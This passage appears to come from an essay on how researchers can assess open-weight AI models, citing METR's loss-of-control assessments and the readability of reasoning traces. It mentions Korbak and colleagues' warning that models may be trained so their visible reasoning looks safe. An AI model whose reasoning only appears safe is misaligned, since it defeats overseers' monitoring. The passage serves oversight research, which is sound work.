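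Researchers can study open-weight models without such negotiations. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists past assessments of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as partnerships, and those of DeepSeek's and Qwen's as having had "no company involvement". Researchers can read an open model's traces, publish them in full and let others repeat the work. They can also check whether developers who expect the public to read their models' reasoning end up training it to look safe, as Korbak and colleagues warn. However, rivals can copy the same traces, and what researchers learn from them may not apply to closed models.
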